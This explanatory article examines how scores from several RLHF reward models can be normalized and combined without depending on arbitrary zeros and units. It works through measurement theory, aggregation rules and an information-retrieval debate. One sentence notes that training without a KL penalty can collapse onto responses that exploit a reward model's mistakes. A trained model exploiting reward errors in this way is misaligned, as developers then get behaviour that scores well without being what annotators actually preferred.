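# Normalizing and combining multiple reward models without arbitrary scale choices

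## What reward models measure and how their scores are used

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scoring program is often a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. According to *Open Rubric System* (2026), such scores, fitted to pairwise human preferences, are still the standard interface in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that use people's judgements to steer training.

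Many training runs use several reward models. Some developers build a reward ensemble, which is a set of models of the same goal whose errors they hope will differ. Others build separate models for different goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and train one language model on all of them (multi-objective training). In both cases, developers must combine the scores into one number before the training algorithm can use them, and the obvious method is to add them. A sum makes sense only if a point on one model's scale is worth the same as a point on another's. Whether it is depends on what the scores measure, which in turn depends on the data the reward models learn from.

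### From comparisons to scores

The typical data are comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability of a choice as

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

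Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 4 to 98%. A lead of d means odds of e^d to 1, and a lead of 1 is called one logit. Because leads add, odds multiply. If annotators prefer A to B at 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, the odds for A over C must be 6 to 1. Suppes and Zinnes (1963) prove in *Basic Measurement Theory* that Bradley-Terry scores exist whenever the choice frequencies obey this multiplication rule.

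The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 300 from the score of every response to another therefore changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the fit to the data. In general, r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt, are equivalent for these comparisons. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that only differences between scores, not individual scores, can be interpreted as logits.

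A trained network outputs definite numbers, so it has some definite C(x), but the training comparisons do not determine which one. *ResponseRank* (2025) draws a more general conclusion from the statistics of choice models: scores are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) encounters the problem with a single reward model. It aims to stop sampling when a better response is no longer worth the wait, but finds it unclear what subtracting a penalty for waiting time from a raw reward would mean, since raw scores are not comparable across prompts, language models or reward functions.

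A convention can fix the constant C(x), which pairwise comparisons leave undetermined. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the sum towards zero and so determines C(x). This makes scores from different reward models comparable. Without it, the median or minimum of an ensemble has no meaning, because each member has its own C(x). Reward models trained on labels for single responses ("toxic", "not toxic") do not need such a convention, because their score can be the logit of the probability that the response is good, which is zero when that probability is 50%.

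### The unit is the noise of the annotators

Doubling all scores changes the predicted probabilities, for example from 73% to 88%, so the unit of the scores looks better founded than the zero. But this effect depends on an assumption about annotators, which a longer derivation of the formula makes explicit.

In the Bradley-Terry model, as presented in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an annotator forms an impression of each response's value, r(x, y) plus a random error, and picks the response with the better impression. The errors follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) derives by integration that, when several options carry independent errors of this kind, option k is chosen with probability e^(value of k) divided by the sum of the same exponentials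 over all options. With two options, this is the sigmoid formula. The derivation assumes that the errors have a fixed spread. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the Bradley-Terry model is the special case of a wider family in which the scale parameter of the noise equals 1.

Let q be the quality that annotators are trying to judge, and let k be how consistently they judge it, so that they prefer y₂ to y₁ with probability σ(k · (q(y₂) − q(y₁))). A reward model that assumes k = 1, without anyone having measured it, learns r = k · q plus an offset C(x) that depends only on the prompt. A model trained on careful annotators' choices therefore gives larger score differences than one trained on hasty annotators' choices, even for the same responses with the same differences in quality. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023),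 which calls k the rationality coefficient, k can't be estimated from choices alone without a calibration reward whose values are already known.

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) face the same problem when they estimate a separate reliability for each crowdworker. Their likelihood contains only the product of reliability and score difference, so doubling all scores and halving all reliabilities leaves it unchanged. They fix the scale by convention, centring the scores and rescaling them to a root mean square of 1 after every round of estimation. Fang and colleagues let the noise vary from response to response, which also leaves the scale undetermined because score and noise can grow together without changing the predicted choices. They therefore add labels that record whether a response clears a low threshold and whether it clears a high one. Two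 thresholds are enough to determine both score and noise, but the unit is then the distance between the thresholds, which the designers choose.

Disagreement between annotators also gets into the unit. Imagine that 60% of annotators would always choose A and 40% would always choose B, all of them with conviction. The Bradley-Terry lead of A is the logit of 0.6, about 0.4, the same as if everyone found the two responses nearly equal. Fang and colleagues describe this as disagreement that the model can absorb only by shrinking the margin. (Pooling can affect the order as well: with evenly sampled pairs, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, one point for each response ranked below.)

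In a helpfulness model, one logit is the difference in helpfulness at which annotators prefer the more helpful response by odds of 2.7 to 1. In a harmlessness model, one logit is the difference in harmlessness that produces the same odds among people judging a different question, perhaps with clearer instructions or more agreement among themselves. Adding the raw scores treats these two units as equally valuable. That is a further assumption, about values, and comparisons on helpfulness alone and harmlessness alone cannot test it, however many are collected.

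Developers can learn how people trade one reward against another from overall judgments of responses, in which people weigh the different qualities together. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) models these judgments as Bradley-Terry choices on a weighted sum of several rewards. Multiplying all the weights and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the overall size of the weights is a convention (the paper makes them sum to 1). But if the compared responses vary enough in each reward independently, the choices determine the ratios of the weights, and therefore how much of one reward people give up for a unit of another. Developers who train each reward model on its own question have not collected the data needed to learn these ratios. *DARC* (2026) takes the more common approach. It notes that reward models may differ in both scale and offset, and it rescales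 their scores for each prompt before combining them.

### What training does with a score

Developers use reward scores in three main ways, and an arbitrary unit matters differently in each.

Best-of-n selection does not change the language model. For each prompt, the model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Each answer therefore takes n responses' worth of computation. Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so doubling or cubing every score would select the same response.

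Training with a KL penalty changes the model itself. Write π for the policy, the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, and π₀ for the base policy, the model before this stage of training. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes

average of r(x, y) over responses from π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over responses from π of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from π₀. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training without such a penalty can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

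The problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

For a fixed prompt, collecting terms shows that the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two are equal, so that distribution maximizes the objective. Algorithms such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) only approximate this solution. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the base policy can produce, and as β grows, it approaches the base policy. A prompt's constant C(x) multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, so it cancels when the weights are normalized.

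The unit of a single reward does not cancel, but adjusting β can compensate for it. Multiplying r by c changes the exponent to c · r / β, which equals r / (β/c), so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. Developers try several values of β anyway, so they lose nothing by starting with the wrong unit. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) states that linear reward functions that differ only by a positive factor yield the same set of optimal policies once β ranges over all its values. Two rewards that only put responses in the same order need not share that set, though they agree when β is zero.

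At β = 1, training multiplies the base policy's odds of y₂ against y₁ by e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)). This factor equals the odds that annotators prefer y₂, because the reward difference is the logit of that preference probability. If annotators favour y₂ 10 to 1, training increases its odds against y₁ tenfold. The noise in annotators' choices therefore directly affects how strongly training changes the policy.

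Many recent training runs use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt the policy samples a group of G responses, the reward model gives them scores r₁, …, r_G, and each response receives an advantage, the number that tells the algorithm how strongly to reinforce it:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean of r₁, …, r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁, …, r_G).

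GRPO makes responses that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. It subtracts the group's mean score, which removes the prompt-dependent offset C(x), and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the unit. With a single reward, multiplying all scores by the same positive number therefore doesn't change the advantages.

### Five responses and two rewards

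Using two reward models is different from using one. For example, two models might score five responses, A to E, to the same prompt. The arithmetic is the same whether the reward models represent the same goal or different goals.

| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Sum | Sum after doubling reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.20 | 5.20 | 6.40 |
| B | 3.6 | 1.40 | 5.00 | 6.40 |
| C | 0.6 | 4.00 | 4.60 | 8.60 |
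| D | 3.4 | 1.28 | 4.68 | 5.96 |
| E | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Reward 1 scores A, B and D close together near the top and C near the bottom. Reward 2 scores C far above A, B and D, which are close together. Both rewards rank E last. A has the highest raw sum, 5.2. If reward 2 is expressed in a unit half as large, all its scores double. The responses are unchanged, as are their order and relative spacing under reward 2, but C now has the highest sum, with 8.6 against 6.4 for A and B.

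A multiplier smaller than two is enough to put C ahead of A. The two tie when reward 2 is multiplied by 3.4/2.8, or about 1.21, which is equivalent to making its unit 18% smaller. Somewhat less consistent annotators for reward 2 than for reward 1 would have produced a discrepancy of this size. B is the runner-up under both rewards, but no multiplier makes it the winner.

In best-of-n selection, the doubling means that the user reads C instead of A. For training with a KL penalty, suppose that the base policy gives all five responses equal probability and that β = 1. The optimal policy for the raw sum then produces A 34% of the time and C 18% of the time. After the doubling, it produces A 9% of the time and C 77% of the time. Adjusting β cannot undo this, because the policy for the doubled scores favours C over A at every positive β. With two rewards, the exponent is (r₁ + c · r₂) / β, where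 β scales the whole sum and c sets the rate at which the policy trades one reward for the other.

GRPO's advantages also depend on the rewards' relative scales if the developer adds the rewards before computing advantages. With the raw sums, A has an advantage of 0.67 and C has 0.36 (using a divisor of five in the variance). With the doubled scores, A has 0.32 and C has 1.08. Dividing by the standard deviation of the sum removes the sum's overall scale but not the differences in scale between the rewards.

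### Scales of measurement and the test of meaningfulness

Measurement theory has a vocabulary for this kind of dependence, much of it from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. His paper *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) proposed classifying scales by how one can change the numbers while keeping them fit for their purpose. These allowed changes are called admissible transformations.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries information, so any increasing transformation is allowed. The hardness scale for minerals, for example, ranks each mineral above those it scratches, and any other increasing series of numbers would record the same facts. On an interval scale, ratios of differences also carry information, so the only allowed changes are multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit with F = (9/5)C + 32 is such a change.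 Suppes and Zinnes add the difference scale, which has a fixed unit and an arbitrary zero, so the only allowed change is adding a constant. Year numbers work this way in calendars with years of equal length. The Thai calendar runs 543 years ahead of the Western one, but both give the same number of years between two events.

Suppes and Zinnes then define a statement about measurements as meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every allowed change of scale. "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" fails this test. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) give the figures in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*: 20°C divided by 10°C is 2, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and their ratio is 1.36. "The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C" passes, since both rises are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. The test applies to whole statements, not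 to addition itself, so some statements that involve sums fail and others pass. If two winter days are −10°C and −5°C and a third is −12°C, the first two add up to less than the third in Celsius (−15 against −12) but more in Fahrenheit (37 against 10.4). A comparison of two months' average temperatures comes out the same in both units, even though averages involve sums.

The test also applies to choices. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, calls a ranking method meaningful if its ranking does not depend on changes of scale. A method that fails the test can still be useful. Stevens conceded that psychologists often got fruitful results from averages that ordinal data do not strictly support, and Ferrante and colleagues report that researchers still dispute how binding his rules are. With reward models, however, failing the test means that part of the trained policy's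 behavior follows from a convention that nobody chose on its merits.

With a single reward, best-of-n selection needs only an ordinal scale, GRPO's advantages need an interval scale, and the policy that a given β produces needs a difference scale. Suppes and Zinnes prove that Bradley-Terry scores, in the logistic form above, make up a difference scale. They also show that scores from Louis Thurstone's closely related model, which has normally distributed noise, make up only an interval scale when the size of the noise is left free. The results differ because the Bradley-Terry model fixes the size of the noise by definition. Suppes and Zinnes see no mathematical reason to insist on either version, but they advise against an extra noise parameter unless it has a clear psychological interpretation.

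That advice is sensible for a single experiment with a single group of judges. But when separate reward models are trained for separate goals, the parameter can be interpreted as the consistency of each group of annotators, which may differ between groups. The statement "the raw sum picks A" is meaningful if both rewards in the example are difference scales, since adding a constant to either reward raises all five sums equally, but not if they are interval scales with independent units. Treating the rewards as difference scales is easiest to defend for an ensemble whose members all learned from the same comparisons. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it depends on the unproven assumption that one logit of helpfulness is equal to one logit of harmlessness.

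## Which operations on rewards survive a change of scale

Pairwise comparisons leave a reward model's zero undetermined for every prompt, and they fix its unit only if the noise in annotators' judgements has a known size. A developer can check how much this matters for a given combining rule by changing the scales and seeing whether the rule still ranks the responses to a prompt in the same order. Three tests cover the changes that are relevant to reward models, with k numbering the models:

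- Zero test: each model may add its own constant for each prompt, so that rₖ(x, y) becomes rₖ(x, y) + Cₖ(x).
- Unit test: each model may also multiply all its scores by its own positive number aₖ.
- Order test: each model may apply any increasing transformation of its own.

Each test permits everything that the one above it permits, so a rule that fails the zero test fails all three.

Any operation on ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models must pass the zero test, because the training data never determine Cₖ(x). The unit test matters to anyone who doubts that a logit from one group of annotators is equivalent to a logit from another. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) defends the unit test for different evidence, where an observer infers each person's reward function from the policy that is best for that person. That policy determines neither the zero nor the unit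 of the reward. The order test suits a developer who trusts a model's ranking of responses but not the sizes of the gaps between their rewards.

### Sums and weights

The plain sum passes the zero test. The constants add the same total, C₁(x) + C₂(x) + …, to the score of every response to a prompt, so the order of the combined scores and the differences between them stay the same. The sum fails the unit test, because doubling reward 2 in the running example put C ahead of A.

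Rescaling one reward can also change the ranking under a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, if the weights stay fixed. If reward 2 doubles, the developer has to halve w₂ to be sure of keeping the same ranking. Weights have units, as prices do. A price of 3 dollars per kilogram is the same as 1.36 dollars per pound, so the number has to change when the unit does. A developer who copies a weight of 0.5 on harmlessness from another project, or keeps it after retraining the harmlessness model on a new group's judgements, may be applying it to a reward with a different scale.

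### Minimum, median and mean minus standard deviation

Developers of reward ensembles often want a cautious rule that gives a response a low score when the models disagree about it. Eisenstein and colleagues try the minimum, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation across models. All of these compare one model's score for a response with another's, so the arbitrary constants in each model's scores can affect the result.

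In the running example, taking the minimum of the two rewards selects B, whose lower score is 1.40, against 1.28 for D, 1.20 for A, 0.60 for C and 0 for E. Adding 3 to every reward 2 score makes no difference to the comparisons, but the lower scores become 4.0 for A, 3.6 for B, 3.4 for D, 0.6 for C and 0 for E, so the minimum now selects A. If the added constant is 2.8 or more, reward 1 is lower or tied for every response, and the minimum equals reward 1. If the constant is −3.4 or less, the minimum equals reward 2 and selects C. The rule was meant to use the more sceptical model's score, but it uses the score of whichever model has the lower zero.

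The median passes the zero test with two models, where it equals the average, but fails with three. Suppose three models give response P the scores 0, 3 and 2, and response Q the scores 1, 1 and 1. P has the higher median, 2 against 1. Subtracting 10 from both of the second model's scores leaves P with 0, −7 and 2, and Q with 1, −9 and 1. The medians are now 0 for P and 1 for Q, so Q wins, although two of the three models still score P higher.

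For two models, the mean minus the standard deviation equals the minimum, because the standard deviation of two numbers (dividing by two in the variance) is half the distance between them. The calculation for the minimum therefore applies unchanged. In larger ensembles, a higher score from one model can lower the combined score. Suppose four of five models have equal constants and the fifth has a much larger one. Expanding the standard deviation then gives a combined score of approximately a constant plus 0.3 times the sum of the first four models' scores, minus 0.2 times the fifth model's score.

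These rules belong to one family. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a cautious combined reward, −β · log(average of e^(−r/β)), where the average runs over the possible rewards of a response and β is the strength of the KL penalty. For an ensemble, it approaches the minimum as β goes to zero and the mean as β grows, and the first two terms of its expansion are the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Adding an arbitrary constant Cₖ(x) to model k multiplies that model's term in the average by e^(−Cₖ(x)/β), so the constants act as weights on the models. These weights affect the ranking except in the limit where the formula becomes the plain mean.

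*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports scores from ten independently trained reward models for the same human-preferred responses. The median variance across models exceeds 3.81 in every dataset, which corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly two logits. Some of that variance could come simply from different constants in the models' scores. The paper therefore repeats the measurement on the difference between the preferred and the rejected response, where constants cancel and shifted copies of one model would agree exactly. A penalty for disagreement should use such differences or models with a common zero. If every model adds the same constant, the minimum, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation all rise by that constant, and the ranking of responses doesn't change. This is why Eisenstein and colleagues fix C(x) during training before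 they use these aggregates.

### Normalizing within a prompt

A z-score within a prompt applies GRPO's advantage formula to one model's scores. It subtracts the mean score over the prompt's responses from each score, then divides by the standard deviation of those scores (sₖ for model k). Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to all the scores. A change of unit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same aₖ, which cancels. The same argument works for range normalization, which subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range. Since the normalized scores do not change, anything computed from them, including their minimum or median, passes the unit test.

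Z-scores and range scores are ratios of differences within one model's rewards. In *On the Mathematical Modelling of Measurement*, Barzilai counts such ratios as well-defined even for quantities that have no absolute zero, and includes preference among these quantities.

*RVPO* (2026) explains that basic GRPO adds the raw rewards and normalizes the total, while a variant called GDPO (Group Decoupled Policy Optimization) computes z-scores for each reward and then combines them. Because GDPO normalizes first, only its result stays the same when one reward's units change. The *ABot-OCR Technical Report* (2026) describes a method of this type for a model that reads documents. It standardizes four rewards among the samples for one prompt, adds them with weights of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, and then rescales the result over a batch of prompts. The weights multiply z-scores, so they don't depend on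 the rewards' units, and the final rescaling can't reorder the responses because it applies to all of them equally.

Neither kind of normalization passes the order test. In the running example, lowering C's reward 2 score from 4.0 to 1.5 doesn't change reward 2's ranking, since C stays on top. But it gives B the highest sum of z-scores and the highest sum of range scores, neither of which B had before.

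The opposite objection is that normalization removes too much. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which describes training a planning agent for mobile phones, rejects normalizing each reward separately because dividing a reward by its own standard deviation changes its effective weight and can reorder the agent's attempts. This is correct because a sum of z-scores weights each reward by 1/sₖ, which varies from prompt to prompt. The objection matters when designers chose the units deliberately, for example by making an efficiency bonus small relative to the reward for success, but not for two Bradley-Terry models whose units nobody chose. The paper's method keeps the combined reward as designed and, in groups where most attempts succeed, sets a minimum for the divisor so that small differences in efficiency aren't magnified.

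### The trap in dataset-wide standardization

Normalizing each reward model's scores with a single mean and standard deviation computed over a whole dataset fails the zero test, even though it looks like the same operation as before.

With equally many responses per prompt, the variance of a model's scores over the dataset splits into two parts:

pooled variance = average variance within prompts + variance of the prompts' mean scores.

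The constant Cₖ(x) adds the same amount to every score for a prompt, so it changes the prompt's mean but not the variance within the prompt. If a model's constants happen to vary widely across prompts, its pooled standard deviation is large, and dividing by it shrinks the differences between responses to the same prompt, which are the only differences that the comparisons measured.

Suppose the dataset has two prompts, each with five responses that score as in the running example. The pooled standard deviations are 1.67 for reward 1 and 1.31 for reward 2. Dividing by these and adding puts C first with a total of 3.41, ahead of A with 3.31 (subtracting the pooled means would lower all totals equally). If we then add 3 to reward 2 on one prompt and subtract 3 on the other, reward model 2 fits its training comparisons as well as before, but the pooled standard deviation of reward 2 rises to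 3.27. Dividing by this larger number leaves reward 2 with only 40% of its former weight, so A now beats C by more than a point on both prompts.

An inflated standard deviation would do little damage with a single reward, because dividing by it is equivalent to changing β, as *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) observes. When two rewards are combined, however, it changes their relative weight.

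The remedy is to subtract each prompt's mean from its rewards before computing the standard deviation. The developer can still compute one standard deviation over the whole dataset, and the result passes the unit test as long as each model's unit is the same for all prompts. Dividing by a separate standard deviation for each prompt passes even when the unit varies between prompts.

Recent recipes do not always include this precaution. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) standardizes each of three rewards with its mean and standard deviation over the current batch. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) does the same for two auxiliary rewards, explaining that their scales differ across prompts. If a batch mixes prompts, a single mean and standard deviation can't remove these differences, and differences in level between prompts inflate the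 standard deviation. The effect is probably small in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, where each auxiliary reward has a weight of at most 0.1. It could be larger where a preference model with free constants supplies one of the main rewards.

### Gains over a reference response

Another way to remove the constants is to measure each response by its gain over one fixed response to the same prompt. If the developer then multiplies the gains instead of adding them, the units don't affect the ranking either. Changing the scale of each model k multiplies all of its gains by aₖ, so the same factor a₁ · a₂ · … multiplies every product.

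With E as the reference, the gains in the running example equal the scores, because E scores zero on both rewards. The products of the gains are 4.80 for A, 5.04 for B, 2.40 for C and 4.35 for D, so B wins. No weighted sum could pick B, but the product favours responses that do fairly well on both rewards. The product fails the order test, because squaring reward 1 keeps the order of its scores but changes the products to 19.2 for A and 18.1 for B, so A now beats B.

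The reference has to be a real response that each model scores, not a fixed number, so that its score shifts along with the others. If reward 2 rises by 3 and the developer multiplies the raw scores, A gets 4.0 × 4.2 = 16.8 and B gets 3.6 × 4.4 = 15.84, so A wins. This explains why papers seem to disagree about whether the product rule depends on scale. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends the geometric mean of the rewards, which ranks options as their product does, partly because nobody needs to tune the rewards' relative scales. Economists call this Nash welfare, and *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses it as its main example of combining several parties' rewards in RLHF. Alamdari and colleagues, however, list Nash welfare among the rules that do depend on scale. Both are right, because changing a reward's unit leaves the geometric mean's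 ranking the same, but moving its zero can change the ranking. Measuring each reward from the reference response's score fixes the zero. In bargaining theory, where the product rule originated, the reference is the outcome if the parties reach no agreement, and *S2T-RLHF* (2026) lists scale invariance among the four properties that characterize Nash's solution.

There are few alternatives to the product for combining gains over a reference. Like lengths, these gains form a ratio scale, with a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, cite a theorem on combining positive quantities whose units are independent of one another. If the result must also be on a ratio scale, the only continuous rules are products of powers, a · x₁^c₁ · x₂^c₂ · … . The exponents act as weights, but unlike the weights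 in a sum, they are pure numbers that don't change when a unit changes.

A developer training with a KL penalty should use the logarithm of the product of the rewards as the reward. Rescaling the individual rewards by factors a₁, a₂, … then adds the same constant, log a₁ + log a₂ + …, to every response's reward, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the developer used the product itself, the KL coefficient β would have to change to keep the same policy.

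The rule has two weaknesses. First, two losses multiply to a positive product. With D as the reference, E is worse on both rewards (−3.4 and −1.28), yet its product is +4.35, the highest of all. The developer must therefore exclude responses that fall below the reference on any reward, which here leaves only B. Second, the choice of reference can change the winner. A reference response with 0 on reward 1 and −3 on reward 2 would give the same gains as the raised scores did, and A would win.

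Wang and colleagues also start from a reference response, but they add up log σ(rₖ(y) − rₖ(reference)), the logarithm of the probability that annotators prefer the response to the reference. The constant cancels in the subtraction, so the rule passes the zero test. Without the subtraction it would fail, because, as they point out, any non-linear transformation of a raw reward is sensitive to C(x). The unit doesn't cancel, so changing it can change the ranking. With E as the reference, B has the highest probability of beating it on both rewards if the two judgements are independent, 78% against 75% for A. Multiplying reward 2 by 4 raises these figures to 97.0% for B and 97.4% for A, which puts A ahead of B. This dependence on the unit is expected, because the rule reads scores as log-odds and its formula holds only when they are measured in logits.

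### Ranks, and the results side by side

A rank sum, or Borda count, uses only the number of responses that each model ranks below a given one. An increasing transformation does not change those numbers, so the rule passes the order test and therefore the other two.

| Rule | Zero test | Unit test | Order test | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | passes | fails | fails | A |
| Weighted sum, fixed weights | passes | fails | fails | A or C, depending on the weights |
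| Minimum across models | fails | fails | fails | B |
| Median across three or more models | fails | fails | fails | – |
| Mean minus standard deviation across models | fails | fails | fails | B |
| Sum after dividing by a standard deviation pooled over prompts | fails | fails | fails | – |
| Sum of z-scores within the prompt | passes | passes | fails | C |
| Sum of range scores within the prompt | passes | passes | fails | A |
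| Product of gains over E | passes | passes | fails | B |
| Sum of log-sigmoids of gains over E | passes | fails | fails | B |
| Rank sum | passes | passes | passes | B |

The four rules that pass the unit test pick three different responses between them. If a rule passes, its choice didn't depend on the arbitrary scale of the rewards, but it may still weigh the rewards badly.

### What is possible on ordinal scales

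The table covers rules that people use. Mathematicians have also studied which of all possible rules pass such tests. For ordinal scales, the answer depends heavily on whether the inputs share a scale.

Suppose first that the reward models share a scale, so that any transformation applies to all inputs at once. For example, several graders might mark responses as bad, weak, fair, good or excellent and mean the same by each word. If the grades are numbered, renumbering them in the same order can change which response has the higher average. Marichal and Mesiar compare the pair (3, 5), which has a mean of 4, with the pair (1, 8), which has a mean of 4.5. Relabelling 3 as 4 and 5 as 7, with 1 and 8 unchanged, keeps the order of all four numbers but raises the first mean to 5.5, above the second. Order statistics, which are the minimum, the maximum, the median and the other positions in the sorted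 list, give comparisons that survive such relabelling. They are the only rules that do so while also treating all inputs alike, never falling when an input rises, and returning the common value when all inputs agree.

If the rewards share an interval scale, they can be averaged. Marichal reports that the minimum, the maximum and the arithmetic mean are then the only rules that treat inputs alike, never fall when an input rises, and give the same result for a square table of scores whether you first combine the scores within each row or within each column.

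When each input has its own ordinal scale, almost no way of combining the inputs survives a change of scale. Marichal and Mesiar's survey gives the result for inputs that range over an open interval, such as all real numbers. A rule that computes a response's combined score from that response's own scores alone must be either a transformed copy of a single input or a constant. If the rule must also treat the inputs alike, it must be a constant.

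To see why for two reward models, suppose that model 1 scores X above Y, model 2 scores Y above X, and the rule ranks X above Y. Take any other pair of responses, X′ and Y′, on which the models disagree in the same way. Some increasing transformation of reward 1 carries the scores of X and Y to those of X′ and Y′, and another does the same for reward 2. The rule's ranking must stay the same under these transformations, so it ranks X′ above Y′. The rule therefore follows model 1 whenever the models disagree. Nor can the rule treat every disagreement as a tie. A response with scores (3, 0) would then tie with both (1, 1) and (2, 2), so those two would tie with each other, although both models score (2, 2) higher.

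The argument uses only two scores from each model at a time. Changing a model's zero and unit can map any two different scores to any other two in the same order, so the argument already applies to the unit test. Every rule in the table that passes the unit test must therefore use something besides the response's own scores. Z-scores, range scores and ranks use the other responses in the comparison set, and the product of gains uses the reference.

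### A dispute over averages in information retrieval

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, disagree about how far such results should govern practice. They often compare search engines by averaging reciprocal rank over many queries. Reciprocal rank is 1 if the first relevant document is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. In 2017 Norbert Fuhr listed averaging reciprocal ranks first among common mistakes, because dropping from first place to second lowers the score as much as dropping from second place to finding nothing. He concluded that reciprocal rank is only an ordinal scale and that it should not be averaged.

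Ferrante, Fuhr and colleagues proposed repairing a measure by replacing each result list's value with its position when all possible lists are sorted by that measure. Applying this to seven common measures on standard test collections changed, on average, about 25% of the decisions about which systems differ significantly.

Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, defends the old practice with the example of a university whose four professorial ranks are ordinal but have weekly salaries from $700 to $1,000. Ten professors cost $8,250 a week, and their average salary of $825 is a proper figure even though the salaries rise in unequal steps. Moffat argues that numbers assigned to ordered categories can be averaged if there is an external reason for each number. If a search company found that users value a list at 1 cent when the relevant document comes first and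 half a cent when it comes second, reciprocal rank would be the right measure for those users, and changing the spacing of its values would distort a sound result.

In *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022), Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr answer that Moffat confuses meaningfulness in the technical sense with making sense, and that having a rationale for some numbers doesn't make statements about them invariant. In their example, the geometric mean of five temperatures is higher for Paris than for Rome in Celsius (5.40 against 5.27) but lower in Fahrenheit (46.74 against 48.17), so the order depends on the scale, as it does with the product of raw rewards. They also maintain that an interval scale requires equally spaced steps, which Moffat denies. In 2023, *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* developed the equal-spacing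 view, and *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* argued again for reciprocal rank.

The dispute over spacing hardly matters for reward models, because their scores vary continuously. Moffat's demand for an external reason for the numbers still applies, and the raw sum of two separately trained rewards doesn't meet it. He grants that averages deserve little interpretation when the observer is free to choose the numbers. But he accepts choices that people can defend, such as conference chairs scoring referees' verdicts from −3 to +3, provided they settle the numbers before seeing which papers benefit. By that standard, a developer may set an exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness and argue for it, but neither side of the dispute would accept adding raw logits just because they are available.

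Moffat's objection to the repair also applies to rank sums, which likewise replace values with positions. Under Reward 2, C scores 2.6 points above the next response, while A, B and D are within 0.2 of one another. If those distances reflect real differences in quality, rank sums discard that information.

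## Impossibility results for rewards that cannot be compared

Every rule in the table that passes the unit test uses something besides a response's own scores. Economists found the same restriction much earlier, when studying how to weigh the interests of people whose well-being has no common scale. Their theorems show which assumptions force a combining rule to follow a single reward model, and what a developer must add or give up to avoid that.

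### Social choice with reward models

Social choice theory studies how to combine several people's views into one ranking. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 framework uses only each person's ranking of the alternatives. In 1970 Amartya Sen replaced each ranking with a utility function, which assigns a number to every alternative. A profile is a list of utility functions, one per person, and a social welfare functional is a rule that assigns a ranking of the alternatives to each profile.

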